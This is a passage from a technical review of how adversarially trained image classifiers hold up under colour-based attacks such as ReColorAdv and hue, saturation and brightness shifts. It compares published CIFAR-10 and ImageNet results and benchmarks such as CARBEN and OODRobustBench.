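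The two sets of CIFAR-10 results from Dai and colleagues come from networks with the same architecture, training method and radii, and nearly the same accuracy on the attacks they trained against. The L2-trained networks, for instance, score 69.7% and 70.0% under the L2 attack, but they are 11 points apart under ReColorAdv. The L-infinity-trained pair is 6 points apart under ReColorAdv. Dai and colleagues don't explain these differences. They may have trained the networks separately, in which case robustness to recolouring varies between training runs much more than robustness to the noise used in training. A gap of 5 or 10 points between single models in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one kind of training is better. The gap between L-infinity and L2 training at a radius of 0.5 is larger and appears in both sets.

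Dai and colleagues give no standard-trained baseline, but they test CIFAR-10 networks trained against very different distortions. Networks trained to withstand artificial snow, wood-grain patterns and kaleidoscope patterns kept only 2.6%, 1.3% and 0.8% accuracy under ReColorAdv, despite clean accuracies above 93%. One trained against JPEG attacks, which alter the compressed form of a picture, kept 34.7%, about the same as the weaker of the two L2-trained networks. Protection against recolouring depends on which changes a network has learned to withstand, not merely on exposure to difficult pictures, and L-infinity noise at 8/255 is one of the more useful changes to train against.

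## Shifting the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of a whole image

ReColorAdv adjusts thousands of numbers but can change each colour only slightly. Simpler attacks adjust one to five numbers, apply them to every pixel alike, and can turn a red car green. L-infinity-trained classifiers are less accurate than standard-trained ones against several of these simpler attacks.

### Hue, saturation and value

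HSV is a way of describing colours by hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is colourfulness, from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid version of the hue. Value is simply the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers. For a pixel in which red is the largest,

$$V=\max(R,G,B)\qquad S=\frac{V-\min(R,G,B)}{V}\qquad H=60^\circ\times\frac{G-B}{V-\min(R,G,B)}$$

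and similar formulas give the hue when green or blue is the largest.

The strong red pixel from the ReColorAdv example, (0.80, 0.20, 0.15), has a value of 0.80, a saturation of about 0.81 and a hue of about 5°. Shifting its hue by 120° turns it into a strong green, (0.15, 0.80, 0.20). The red channel drops by 0.65, or about 166 levels out of 255, which is more than 20 times the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255 and 6.5 times the limit for the RGB version of ReColorAdv.

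A hue shift doesn't change pure greys, because they have no hue. It also leaves V unchanged, but V is a poor measure of how bright a colour looks. The usual greyscale conversion formula gives the pixel above a brightness of 0.37 when it is red and 0.54 after the shift turns it green. A hue shift therefore changes the pattern of light and dark in an image as well as its colours.

### A thousand random colour shifts

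Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, searched for harmful combinations of hue and saturation by trial and error. Their reasoning was that people name objects by shape more than by colour, so a classifier ought to recognise a frog of any colour. For each picture, the attack works like this:

1. Choose a random hue shift anywhere on the colour wheel.
2. Choose a random saturation shift between −i/1000 and i/1000, where i is the number of trials so far.
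3. Apply both shifts to every pixel. Hues that pass the end of the scale wrap round to the beginning, and saturations below 0 or above 1 go back to the nearest limit.
4. Stop if the classifier's label has changed. Otherwise try again, up to 1,000 times.

The first trial shifts only the hue, because the saturation range starts at zero. The range then widens steadily, so the attack tries small saturation changes before large ones. By the last trials, it can remove all colour from an image or make every pixel fully saturated. The search needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients.

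Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on three CIFAR-10 networks: a VGG16 (an older type of network) with standard training, a VGG16 trained with randomly colour-shifted images, and the L-infinity-trained model of Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-trained VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 6% |
| L-infinity-trained (Mądry) | 87.3% | 8.4% | 10% |
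| VGG16 trained on colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% | 77% |

The introduction gives 8.6% for the Mądry model instead of 8.4%, a trivial difference, and the published workshop version of *Semantic Adversarial Examples* repeats the 8.6%. The accuracies are apparently percentages of all test images, since Hosseini and Poovendran's adversarial examples include images that the network misclassifies without any change.

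In these results, L-infinity training gave almost no protection, but it did no harm. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in architecture as well as training, and both accuracies are so close to zero that a difference between them would be hard to detect.

A targeted version of the attack was much weaker. On pictures that the standard-trained VGG16 classified correctly, it produced the chosen wrong label 35.4% of the time, or about three of the nine wrong labels for an average picture. The untargeted version succeeded on about 94% of these pictures. With only two numbers to adjust, an attacker can usually find some colouring that the network gets wrong, but can't reliably make it output a chosen label.

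Hosseini and Poovendran describe the resulting images as smooth and natural-looking, and show samples in which the object is easy to recognise, but they didn't test this on people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) later included the attack in a study of ImageNet pictures with 346 participants, who had to pass a colour-blindness test and then rated how modified each picture looked. None of the three colour attacks in the study, including this one, produced imperceptible changes.

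None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes depends on colour, so even a visible shift should leave the correct labels unchanged. ImageNet labels are less safe, because a modest hue shift will make an orange look very much like a lemon, which is a separate class.

### A gradient search over five settings

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) replaced random trials with a version of projected gradient descent and added brightness, contrast and rotation. Each change has a single setting, δ, which the attack adjusts separately for each image.

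| Change | New value | Permitted range of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | H + δ, limited to 0–2π | −π to π (the whole wheel) |
| Saturation | S × δ, limited to 0–1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | each colour value + δ, limited to 0–1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | each colour value × δ, limited to 0–1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | the picture turned by δ | −10° to 10° |

Rotation isn't a colour change, so any result that combines all five attacks doesn't measure colour changes alone. The name "contrast" is also slightly misleading. Photo editors usually change contrast by pushing values away from mid-grey or towards it, whereas multiplying every value by 0.7 darkens the picture, most of all in its bright parts. The brightness and contrast attacks are therefore similar, and their effects can add up.

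The search runs like ordinary PGD, except that it adjusts δ instead of the pixel values. Its step size is

$$\eta=\frac{2.5\,(b-a)}{2T}$$

Here a and b are the ends of the permitted range and T is the number of steps, which was ten in the tests. The search ends early if the classifier makes a mistake. When the attack combines several changes, it also searches for a damaging order in which to apply them.

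Hue can vary over a full turn, so the step size is 45° when the attack takes ten steps. Hsiung and colleagues use the same settings as in training, where T was seven. If this means the same step size and not just the same formula, each step is 64°. From one starting point, the attack can try at most eleven hues. If the most harmful hue lies between two of these, the attack may spend its remaining steps moving back and forth across it.

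### L-infinity training made things worse

Hsiung and colleagues tested pairs of networks with the same architecture, one standard-trained and one L-infinity-trained. The table gives their accuracy on clean and attacked images, as a percentage of all test images. The two L-infinity-trained ResNet-50s were trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, and their clean and AutoAttack scores closely match those of the Robustness library's models on the leaderboard. The study includes no L2-trained networks.

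| Change | CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, standard | CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, L-infinity | CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34, standard | CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34, TRADES | ImageNet ResNet-50, standard | ImageNet ResNet-50, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 84.9 | 76.1 | 62.4 |
| Hue | 81.8 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Saturation | 94.0 | 84.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 72.5 | 58.4 |
| Brightness | 92.1 | 77.0 | 89.1 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
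| Contrast | 93.7 | 79.9 | 91.3 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 55.9 |
| Rotation | 88.1 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 77.5 | 68.2 | 51.0 |
| All five | 44.2 | 21.3 | 29.9 | 8.1 | 20.6 | 9.0 |

The standard-trained network is more accurate in every comparison. Under all five changes together, it classifies at least twice as many pictures correctly as its L-infinity-trained counterpart, and the standard WideResNet classifies nearly four times as many correctly as TRADES. A ResNet-50 that Hsiung and colleagues trained on the same five changes plus noise scored 66.0% on CIFAR-10, so a suitably trained network can still recognise most of the pictures.

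This is the reverse of the ReColorAdv result, where L-infinity training raised accuracy from 3.0% to 50.6%. ReColorAdv was flexible enough to defeat a standard-trained network almost completely. A single hue shift is too limited to do that, so the standard-trained network keeps much more of its accuracy.

The retained share accounts for the L-infinity-trained networks' lower clean accuracy. If an L-infinity-trained network kept the same share of its clean accuracy as the standard-trained one, any remaining accuracy gap between them would come entirely from its lower clean accuracy. The last two columns of the next table split the gap into the part due to lower clean accuracy and the part due to keeping a smaller share of it.

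| Test | Retained share, standard | Retained share, L-infinity-trained | Gap in accuracy | From lower clean accuracy | From a smaller retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 | 86% | 81% | 11.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Hue, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 67% | 61% | 12.8 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Brightness, TRADES | 95% | 82% | 19.4 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Contrast, TRADES | 97% | 83% | 20.6 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
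| All five, CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 | 46% | 24% | 22.9 | 3.8 | 19.1 |
| All five, TRADES | 32% | 10% | 21.8 | 2.9 | 18.9 |
| All five, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 27% | 14% | 11.6 | 3.7 | 7.9 |

For hue alone, lower clean accuracy explains most of the gap. The L-infinity-trained networks are also more sensitive to hue, but only by about four points. Extra sensitivity accounts for more than half of TRADES's deficit for brightness and contrast, and for nearly all of the CIFAR-10 deficit for the five changes together. So the claim that L-infinity training makes a classifier more fragile to colour holds rather weakly for hue and much more clearly for brightness.

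The five changes together reduced accuracy more than the single-change results would predict if the changes acted independently. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 kept 24% of its clean accuracy, compared with a predicted 59% or so, and the standard-trained one kept 46%, compared with about 75%. These results need careful interpretation because brightness and contrast can add up to a larger change than either permits alone, and the combined attack also makes more attempts at each image.

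Rotation also causes much of the drop in accuracy. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the changes one at a time. The standard-trained network's accuracy was 50.9% under hue alone, 45.8% once saturation was added, then 33.4% with rotation, 25.8% with brightness and 21.1% with contrast (20.6% in their main results). Rotation therefore lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, more than saturation, brightness or contrast did. They don't report accuracy under the four colour changes without rotation, which would be more relevant here.

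When hue and saturation are shifted together on ImageNet, with no rotation or noise, the standard-trained network scores 45.8% and the L-infinity-trained one 33.9%. These scores are 60% and 54% of the networks' clean accuracies. As with hue alone, most of the 11.9-point gap comes from the L-infinity-trained network's lower clean accuracy.

The deficit also appears on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. TRADES scored 34.7% under all five changes and a standard-trained network 68.7%, although their clean accuracies were close, at 90.3% and 95.4%. Under hue changes alone, both networks kept about 97% of their clean accuracy, presumably because digits can be any colour and the networks had learned little about it. Under brightness changes, however, TRADES scored 77.2% and the standard-trained network 92.2%.

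Other findings are mostly similar. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that adversarially trained ImageNet networks lose more accuracy on average than standard ones under colour-based changes, and that their accuracy varies more from one colour to another. All three L-infinity-trained networks were also far less accurate than the standard one in Croce and colleagues' fog test, which is relevant here because fog lightens an image and reduces its contrast.

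*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) seems to contradict this, because it reports that adversarially trained networks were much more robust than standard ones to rising "saturation". But the paper uses that word for something closer to an extreme change of contrast than to a change of colourfulness. Raising the level pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which removes texture and leaves mostly shapes, and lowering it pushes every value towards mid-grey. This also differs from the contrast attack of Hsiung and colleagues, which scales values up or down from black and chooses the worst setting for each picture. The two results are compatible if adversarial training makes a network less dependent on fine texture but more sensitive to an overall shift in lightness.

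### Adding noise reverses the order

Hsiung and colleagues also combined colour changes with L-infinity noise, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Every standard-trained network then scored 0.0%.

| Attack | Standard-trained, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, saturation and noise | 0.0% | 30.8% | 30.0% | 13.9% |
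| Brightness, contrast and noise | 0.0% | 19.1% | 10.1% | 16.2% |
| All five changes and noise | 0.0% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

L-infinity training helps against this attack only because the attack includes the noise it trains against. Noise alone already reduces the standard-trained networks to 0.0% accuracy, so these results don't show how those networks handle colour. Without noise, L-infinity training lowers accuracy under hue and saturation shifts, so the 31-point gain in the first row is not a gain in robustness to those shifts.

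Combined attacks can cause more errors in the L-infinity-trained networks than the separate attacks added together. On CIFAR-10, hue, saturation and noise separately lower the ResNet-50's accuracy by 16.2, 2.2 and 33.5 points. Even if each had succeeded on different pictures, the network would have classified 35.1% of pictures correctly under every separate attack, but it classified only 30.8% correctly under the combination. The effect is larger for TRADES, which classified 10.1% correctly under combined brightness, contrast and noise, where the same calculation gives at least 26.4%. Darkening a picture may bring a network much closer to a mistake even when it still classifies the picture correctly, so that noise within the trained radius is then enough to cause one.

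### Why one attack leaves 8.4% and the other 70.8%

Both studies attacked the hue of CIFAR-10 images and allowed shifts all the way round the colour wheel, but an L-infinity-trained network had an accuracy of 8.4% in one and 70.8% in the other.

Hosseini and Poovendran tested the model that Mądry and colleagues released, while Hsiung and colleagues tested a ResNet-50. This difference can't explain much of the gap in results, because both networks have clean accuracies of about 87%. The standard-trained networks in the two studies differ even more in their accuracy under attack, at 5.7% and 81.8%. The cause must lie mainly in the attacks, which differ in at least four ways.

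The 70.8% is for hue alone, while the 2018 attack also shifts saturation. When Hsiung and colleagues added saturation shifts on ImageNet, within their own narrow range, the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.9%. If CIFAR-10 behaves similarly, adding saturation would lower accuracy by only a few points, unless the saturation range is wider.

Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 attack allows a far wider range of saturation than Hsiung and colleagues' attack. Hsiung and colleagues multiply saturation by 0.7 to 1.3, so a grey pixel stays grey and a pale one stays pale. Hosseini and Poovendran add to the saturation instead, so a grey road or a white sky can take on a strong colour that a hue shift alone couldn't give it. For example, adding 0.5 to the saturation of a mid-grey pixel, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), can turn it into (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), a clear blue. The hue shift determines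 which colour it becomes.

Two nearly grey pixels that look identical can have quite different hues, because a difference of one level between red and green is enough to decide the hue. A large increase in saturation makes such differences visible and may cover a smooth grey area with coloured speckles. The attack can also remove all colour, which by itself lowers accuracy. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, converted ImageNet pictures to greyscale, and accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% for a standard-trained ResNet-34 and from 66.0% to 49.5% for an L-infinity-trained one.

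The 2018 attack tries up to 1,000 combinations, while the gradient attack tries at most eleven hues from one starting point. The gradient search may be weak. Hosseini and Poovendran found that a single random hue shift fooled the standard-trained VGG16 on more than 14% of pictures. With ten gradient steps, Hsiung and colleagues fooled their standard-trained ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The ResNet-50 may be more robust to hue shifts, but a search that picks the worst of several hues should do clearly better than one random guess.

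An independent reimplementation of the gradient attack, *semantic adversarial examples*, gave 81.65% accuracy under hue shifts for a standard-trained ResNet-50, almost exactly the paper's 81.8%. This makes a programming error unlikely. The match doesn't show that ten steps are enough to find the most harmful hue, because the reimplementation would share any weakness in the search method.

In the 2018 attack, hues that pass the end of the scale wrap around to the beginning, so a blue pixel shifted by half a turn becomes yellow. Hsiung and colleagues' printed formula instead clips them to the end of the scale, which is red, so the same shift turns cyan, blue and magenta pixels all red and erases the boundaries between them. It is hard to guess whether clipping would make the attack stronger or weaker. The released code relies on the image-processing library Kornia and may handle hue differently,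 so clipping may not happen in practice.

The saturation range and the number of attempts seem the most likely main causes, but none of these papers separates their effects on an L-infinity-trained network. In the 2018 experiment on the standard-trained VGG16, the attack's success rate rose from about 14% on the first trial to about 94% after 1,000, but the two effects can't be separated there either because the saturation range widened as the trials went on.

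### The hue grid that would decide it

Testing the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 on a grid of hues would settle much of the question. The test would rotate the hue of each picture through all 360 degrees in one-degree steps, keep saturation fixed, and count the pictures that the network classifies correctly at every step. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would require 3.6 million classifications, which is a small computation by current standards.

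Hsiung and colleagues compared their attack with a grid search and found the grid search weaker, but their grid covered all five changes at once. Ten settings for each change make 100,000 combinations per image, so such a grid has to be coarse. A grid over hue alone can be fine enough to miss almost nothing. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) plots accuracy against hue shift for several image datasets, but it tests ordinary networks and ones with built-in handling of hue, not Lp-trained ones.

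The closest published test is by Kihara and colleagues, who rotated the hue of ImageNet pictures by ten evenly spaced angles, including zero. Averaged over the ten, accuracy was 61.8% for the standard-trained ResNet-34 and 50.6% for the L-infinity-trained one. Leaving out the unshifted pictures lowers the averages to 60.5% and 48.9%, or 82% and 74% of clean accuracy. The L-infinity-trained network had the largest drop of the nine networks compared. This supports, without a gradient search, the finding that L-infinity training slightly increases sensitivity to hue.

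The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kihara and colleagues used RandAugment to train the standard network but not the L-infinity-trained one. RandAugment makes random changes to the training pictures, including their colour and brightness. They also give the L-infinity-trained network's training radius as 8/255, yet its clean accuracy of 66.0% is higher than that of the larger ResNet-50s on the leaderboard that were trained at 4/255. Its effective radius may have been smaller than stated, and they tested its resistance to noise only up to 1/255.

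More importantly, averages can't settle the disagreement over 8.4% and 70.8%. A network that classifies half the images correctly at each angle might fail on the same half every time, in which case an attacker gains nothing by choosing the angle. Or it might fail on different images at different angles, and an attacker could then defeat it on nearly all of them. The average is the same in both cases, and only a count of the images the network classifies correctly at every angle can distinguish them.

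Anyone could make that count, because *Composite-Adv*, the software that Hsiung and colleagues released, includes the networks they tested. If accuracy over the full grid stayed near 70%, the ten-step search would have been adequate, and the wide saturation shifts would be the main reason for the 8.4%. If it fell to 30% or 40%, the published figures for hue would greatly overstate the robustness of both kinds of network, and a proper search might eliminate the small gap between them.

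## Whether stronger Lp robustness brings stronger colour robustness

L-infinity training raises accuracy under ReColorAdv and lowers it under shifts of a whole image's hue or brightness. Both findings come from comparing Lp-trained classifiers with standard-trained ones, so they don't show whether the Lp-trained classifiers that are most robust to Lp attacks are also the most robust to recolouring. If they are, choosing a classifier for its AutoAttack score also brings some colour robustness.

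### How far a recolouring goes beyond the trained radius

Most recolourings land far outside the radius that a network trained at. The table gives the size of four changes to a CIFAR-10 picture.

| Change | Largest change to one value | Multiple of 8/255 | L2 norm | Multiple of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Every value moves by 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 11.1 | 22 |
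| A pure red picture turns pure green | 1.0 | 32 | 45.3 | 91 |
| A grey picture has its hue shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row matches the limit of the RGB version of ReColorAdv, and the second matches the limit of the brightness attack in the five-change test. Hue shifts have no fixed size, because the same rotation can move a value by its full range in one picture and do nothing to another. For a pure red pixel, a rotation of θ degrees towards yellow raises the green value by θ/60. The pixel therefore reaches the L-infinity radius at

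$$\theta = 60^\circ \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.9^\circ$$

and the hue attack permits rotations of up to 180° either way.

L-infinity training covers some very mild recolourings. For example, brightening every value by eight levels is within the allowed change, and is about 16% of a brightness shift of 0.2. The training gives no assurance of robustness to larger shifts.

A change with a large norm doesn't necessarily make the network fail, either. Standard-trained networks keep most of their accuracy under brightness shifts of up to 0.2 but none under noise of 8/255, which is less than a sixth as large by the L-infinity norm. Neither a small nor a large distance from the original picture shows whether robustness carries over, so researchers should measure that before trying to explain it.

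### Leaderboard models under whole-image shifts

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *CARBEN*, set up a leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy when the attack combines all five changes with L-infinity noise. These were the top three for each dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Five changes | Five changes and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 trained on the five changes and noise | 85.4% | 41.9% | 70.3% | 21.7% |
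| | L-infinity-trained WideResNet-34-20 | 85.6% | 56.9% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| | L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the five changes and noise | 60.0% | 20.9% | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| | Robustness library ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 28.9% | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| | Salman WideResNet-50-2 | 68.4% | 38.1% | 9.8% | 1.3% |

The two L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models rank in the opposite order under the five changes from their order on AutoAttack. The WideResNet-70-16, trained with 100 million synthetic images, is 9 points better than the smaller network against noise but 5 points worse against the five changes. It keeps 20% of its clean accuracy under the five changes, while the smaller network keeps 26%. On ImageNet, the Salman model is also 9 points better than the Robustness library model against noise, but both keep 14% of their clean accuracy under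 the five changes.

These pairs aren't a fair sample, because models appear in the top three for doing well on the combined attack. The smaller CIFAR-10 network may be there because it is unusually good with colour for its AutoAttack score. The earlier results for the same attack add two more L-infinity-trained models. In order of AutoAttack score, from about 49% to 66%, the four CIFAR-10 models get 21%, 8%, 22% and 17% under the five changes, with no apparent trend.

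Hsiung and colleagues also compared rankings of the ten models that then led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation between the AutoAttack ranking and the ranking under the five changes was 0.16. It rose to 0.38 when the attack also included noise, which would be expected because AutoAttack measures robustness to that noise.

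They conclude that a ranking based on Lp attacks alone is biased and incomplete. That seems right, but ten models can't show that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. Rough 95% intervals are −0.5 to 0.7 for the first correlation and −0.3 to 0.8 for the second. The ten are also the best of a much larger group, so their AutoAttack scores are bound to be fairly close together, which can hide much of the link between the two kinds of robustness.

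### ReColorAdv across hundreds of models

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems by testing 706 models. These include 396 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained at 8/255 in L-infinity, 239 trained at 0.5 in L2, and 56 ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255 in L-infinity. The other 15 are CIFAR-10 models built to resist other attacks or ordinary image corruptions. Each Lp-trained model was tested against the kind of noise used in its training and six attacks that were not, including ReColorAdv and StAdv, which distorts a picture by moving its pixels.

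For each attack, they fitted a straight line to predict a model's accuracy under that attack from its accuracy under Lp noise. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line accounts for.

| Models | ReColorAdv | Spatial distortion | Same norm, larger radius | Other norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
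| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

For L-infinity-trained models, robustness to noise predicts robustness to ReColorAdv very well. On both datasets, it predicts robustness to ReColorAdv even better than robustness to L2 noise. The relation is much weaker for L2-trained models. The abstract of the published version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), describes the relation between robustness in familiar and unfamiliar conditions as strong, positive and linear. For recolouring, that description is fair for L-infinity training but overstates the relation for L2 training.

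The fit in the L2 row may be loose partly because it pools two groups of models. Li and colleagues took 187 of the 706 models from RobustBench or other published work and trained the rest themselves. Among the L2-trained models, the published ones and the ones they trained follow different lines under several of the unfamiliar attacks, so a single line fits neither group well. For most of the attacks, the fit improved when they removed the weaker models.

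For the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models, by contrast, removing the weaker models lowered the R² for ReColorAdv. The networks the researchers trained themselves are mostly weaker and come from four closely related training methods, whereas the published ones were trained in much more varied ways. The 0.83 therefore describes a set of models that range from poor to excellent, many of them trained similarly. For someone choosing between two good published classifiers, the score against noise is a less reliable guide to robustness against recolouring.

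This may be why the two benchmarks seem to disagree, with Lp and colour robustness hardly related among the ten best models but closely related across several hundred. But the attacks also differ, since ReColorAdv makes small, flexible changes and the five-change attack makes large, uniform ones. Telling the two explanations apart would require running both attacks on the same large set of models, which nobody seems to have done. Li and colleagues have released their models, so the main obstacle is computing time.

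### How much extra robustness arrives

R² measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is. If every 10-point gain in accuracy under noise came with a 1-point gain in accuracy under recolouring, R² would still be close to 1.

For the average of the four unfamiliar attacks that have no Lp limit (ReColorAdv, StAdv and two attacks limited by LPIPS distance), the line for L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models is

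$$\text{accuracy under the four attacks} = 0.67 + 0.37 \times \text{accuracy under noise}$$

with both accuracies in per cent. Ten more points against noise go with 3.7 more points against these attacks. If the line held all the way up, a network that withstood noise perfectly would still get only about 38%. That is a long extrapolation, since the best model in the study gets 71% under noise. The line also fits only moderately well, with an R² of 0.62, and ReColorAdv probably follows a steeper one than the average, because noise robustness predicts the results for StAdv and for one of the LPIPS attacks so poorly.

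Comparisons within one family of models suggest that the source of the extra robustness matters. The averages in this table cover all six unfamiliar attacks, two of which are Lp noise, so they only roughly indicate colour robustness.

| L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models | Accuracy under familiar noise | Average under six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 36 million parameters | 60.9% | 33.6% |
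| WideResNet-106-16, 415 million parameters | 64.8% | 33.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 without extra pictures | 57.2% | 29.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with synthetic pictures | 66.2% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary PGD training | 53.5% | 27.9% |
| PGD training with hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 46.2% |

Making the network eleven times larger gained 4 points against noise and almost nothing against the other attacks. Training on synthetic images gained 9 points against noise and 4 against the others. The network trained on those images is the WideResNet-70-16 from the CARBEN table, so the same model can do better than its predecessors on one set of unfamiliar attacks and still do poorly on another.

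The last pair barely differs under noise but differs by 18 points under the other attacks. Hypersphere embedding rescales a network's internal features and weights to a fixed length, so that only their direction counts. Li and colleagues consider it promising. The gap may also arise because the rescaling makes the network harder for these particular attacks to search, in which case a stronger search would shrink it. Either way, models with similar scores against noise can differ considerably under other attacks.

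### Why noise and ReColorAdv go together

Laidlaw and Feizi had already noticed that robustness transfers more readily between ReColorAdv and noise than between either of them and StAdv. Their explanation is that noise and ReColorAdv both change pixel values in place, while StAdv moves parts of the image.

The larger study fits this explanation well. For the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under noise accounts for 83% of the variation in accuracy under ReColorAdv and 10% under StAdv. But the explanation is incomplete, because a hue or brightness shift also changes every pixel without moving any, yet L-infinity training makes networks somewhat worse at withstanding it.

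Part of the explanation is probably that ReColorAdv can imitate noise. In a small photograph where nearly every pixel has its own shade, the attack's colour function can produce a fine pattern of lighter and darker pixels. Such patterns defeat a standard-trained network, but L-infinity training teaches a network to ignore them. A single brightness setting can't produce them. If this is right, L-infinity training should help less as the colour function becomes smoother. Raising ReColorAdv's smoothness penalty step by step would test this.

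### Average colour as a robust but misleading clue

Noise training might also make networks more sensitive to colour by encouraging them to rely on a picture's average colour. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 can overwrite the faint texture of a frog's skin but can shift the average colour by at most eight levels. Average colour is therefore a more reliable feature than faint texture under noise attacks, but a recolouring attack changes it directly.

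In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto tested how well networks can classify pictures from average colour alone. They replaced every pixel of each test picture with the picture's mean colour and counted how often the network still gave the right label. The training radius is in brackets.

| Network and training norm | Random guessing | Standard-trained | Smallest radius | Largest radius |
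|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L2 | 10% | 8.0% | 16.7% (0.5) | 17.6% (2) |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, L2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% (0.5) | 2.8% (2) |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L2 | 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.34% (0.5) | 0.43% (5) |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L-infinity | 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.35% (0.5/255) | 0.34% (8/255) |

On CIFAR-10 the Lp-trained networks do about twice as well as the standard-trained one, which does no better than guessing. Presumably they have learned that a blue rectangle is more likely to be an aeroplane or a ship than a frog. They also do better on ImageNet, but only by tiny amounts. An improvement of 0.1 percentage points is one picture in a thousand. In the L-infinity series the score doesn't rise steadily with the radius, though it should if stronger noise pushed the network further towards colour. The ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, the usual radius, gets 0.36%, slightly more than the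 one trained at 8/255.

A plain rectangle is also an unusual input for a classifier. A standard-trained network may rely heavily on colour together with texture in ordinary photographs, and produce meaningless predictions when the texture is gone. The experiment shows that Lp-trained networks can use average colour on its own, but it doesn't measure how much weight they give to colour when shape and texture are present.

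The second experiment gets closer to that. Carletti and co-workers added a plain red, green, blue or white border to the photographs and changed nothing else. On ImageNet, a border five pixels wide covers less than 9% of the picture and hides little of the subject, but it lowered the accuracy of the Lp-trained networks by more than twice as many percentage points as that of the standard-trained ones. The Lp-trained networks' loss of accuracy also varied more with the border's colour, which suggests that the colour mattered and not only the pixels it covered.

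Borders take up a larger share of the picture on CIFAR-10, where a one-pixel border covers 12% and a four-pixel border covers 44%. At the larger widths, lost content becomes a serious alternative explanation. Even a thin border adds four long straight edges, which could mislead a network that depends more on outlines. The experiment did not include a grey border matched to each picture's average colour, which would have separated the effect of colour from the effect of the frame.

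Neither experiment involved an attacker. Carletti and co-workers chose the colours in advance and averaged the results over them, whereas an attacker would search for the worst colour for each picture. If a network fails on different pictures with a red border than with a blue one, an attacker who could choose the colour would push accuracy far below the average. The order of the networks could also change, because a standard-trained network that withstands four fixed colours may still fail on a fifth. Standard-trained networks seem to depend less on average colour, yet ReColorAdv's optimised recolouring still reduces their accuracy to 3%.

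### The contrast exception

Tests on ordinary image corruptions can also show which image changes noise-robust models tend to withstand. In *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 6,466 small network designs on CIFAR-10, all with the same seven-step PGD training at 8/255 in L-infinity. They then tested each one on CIFAR-10-C, a standard test set with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

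At the highest strength, the designs that did best under FGSM and PGD noise also did best under 14 of the 15 corruptions, with rank correlations between 0.916 and 0.997. Brightness was one of the 14, with correlations of at least 0.984. The exception was contrast, where the designs that were better against noise tended to be worse at recognising washed-out pictures (correlations between −0.555 and −0.574).

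Noise robustness itself may not be the cause of the negative correlation. In this collection, the rankings by clean accuracy and by accuracy under PGD are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.985, so clean accuracy must also correlate negatively with accuracy at low contrast. The better designs are better at nearly everything, so the 14 positive correlations may also reflect little more than general differences in quality. Every design did badly at the highest strength of contrast damage, so the negative correlation concerns differences among poor scores.

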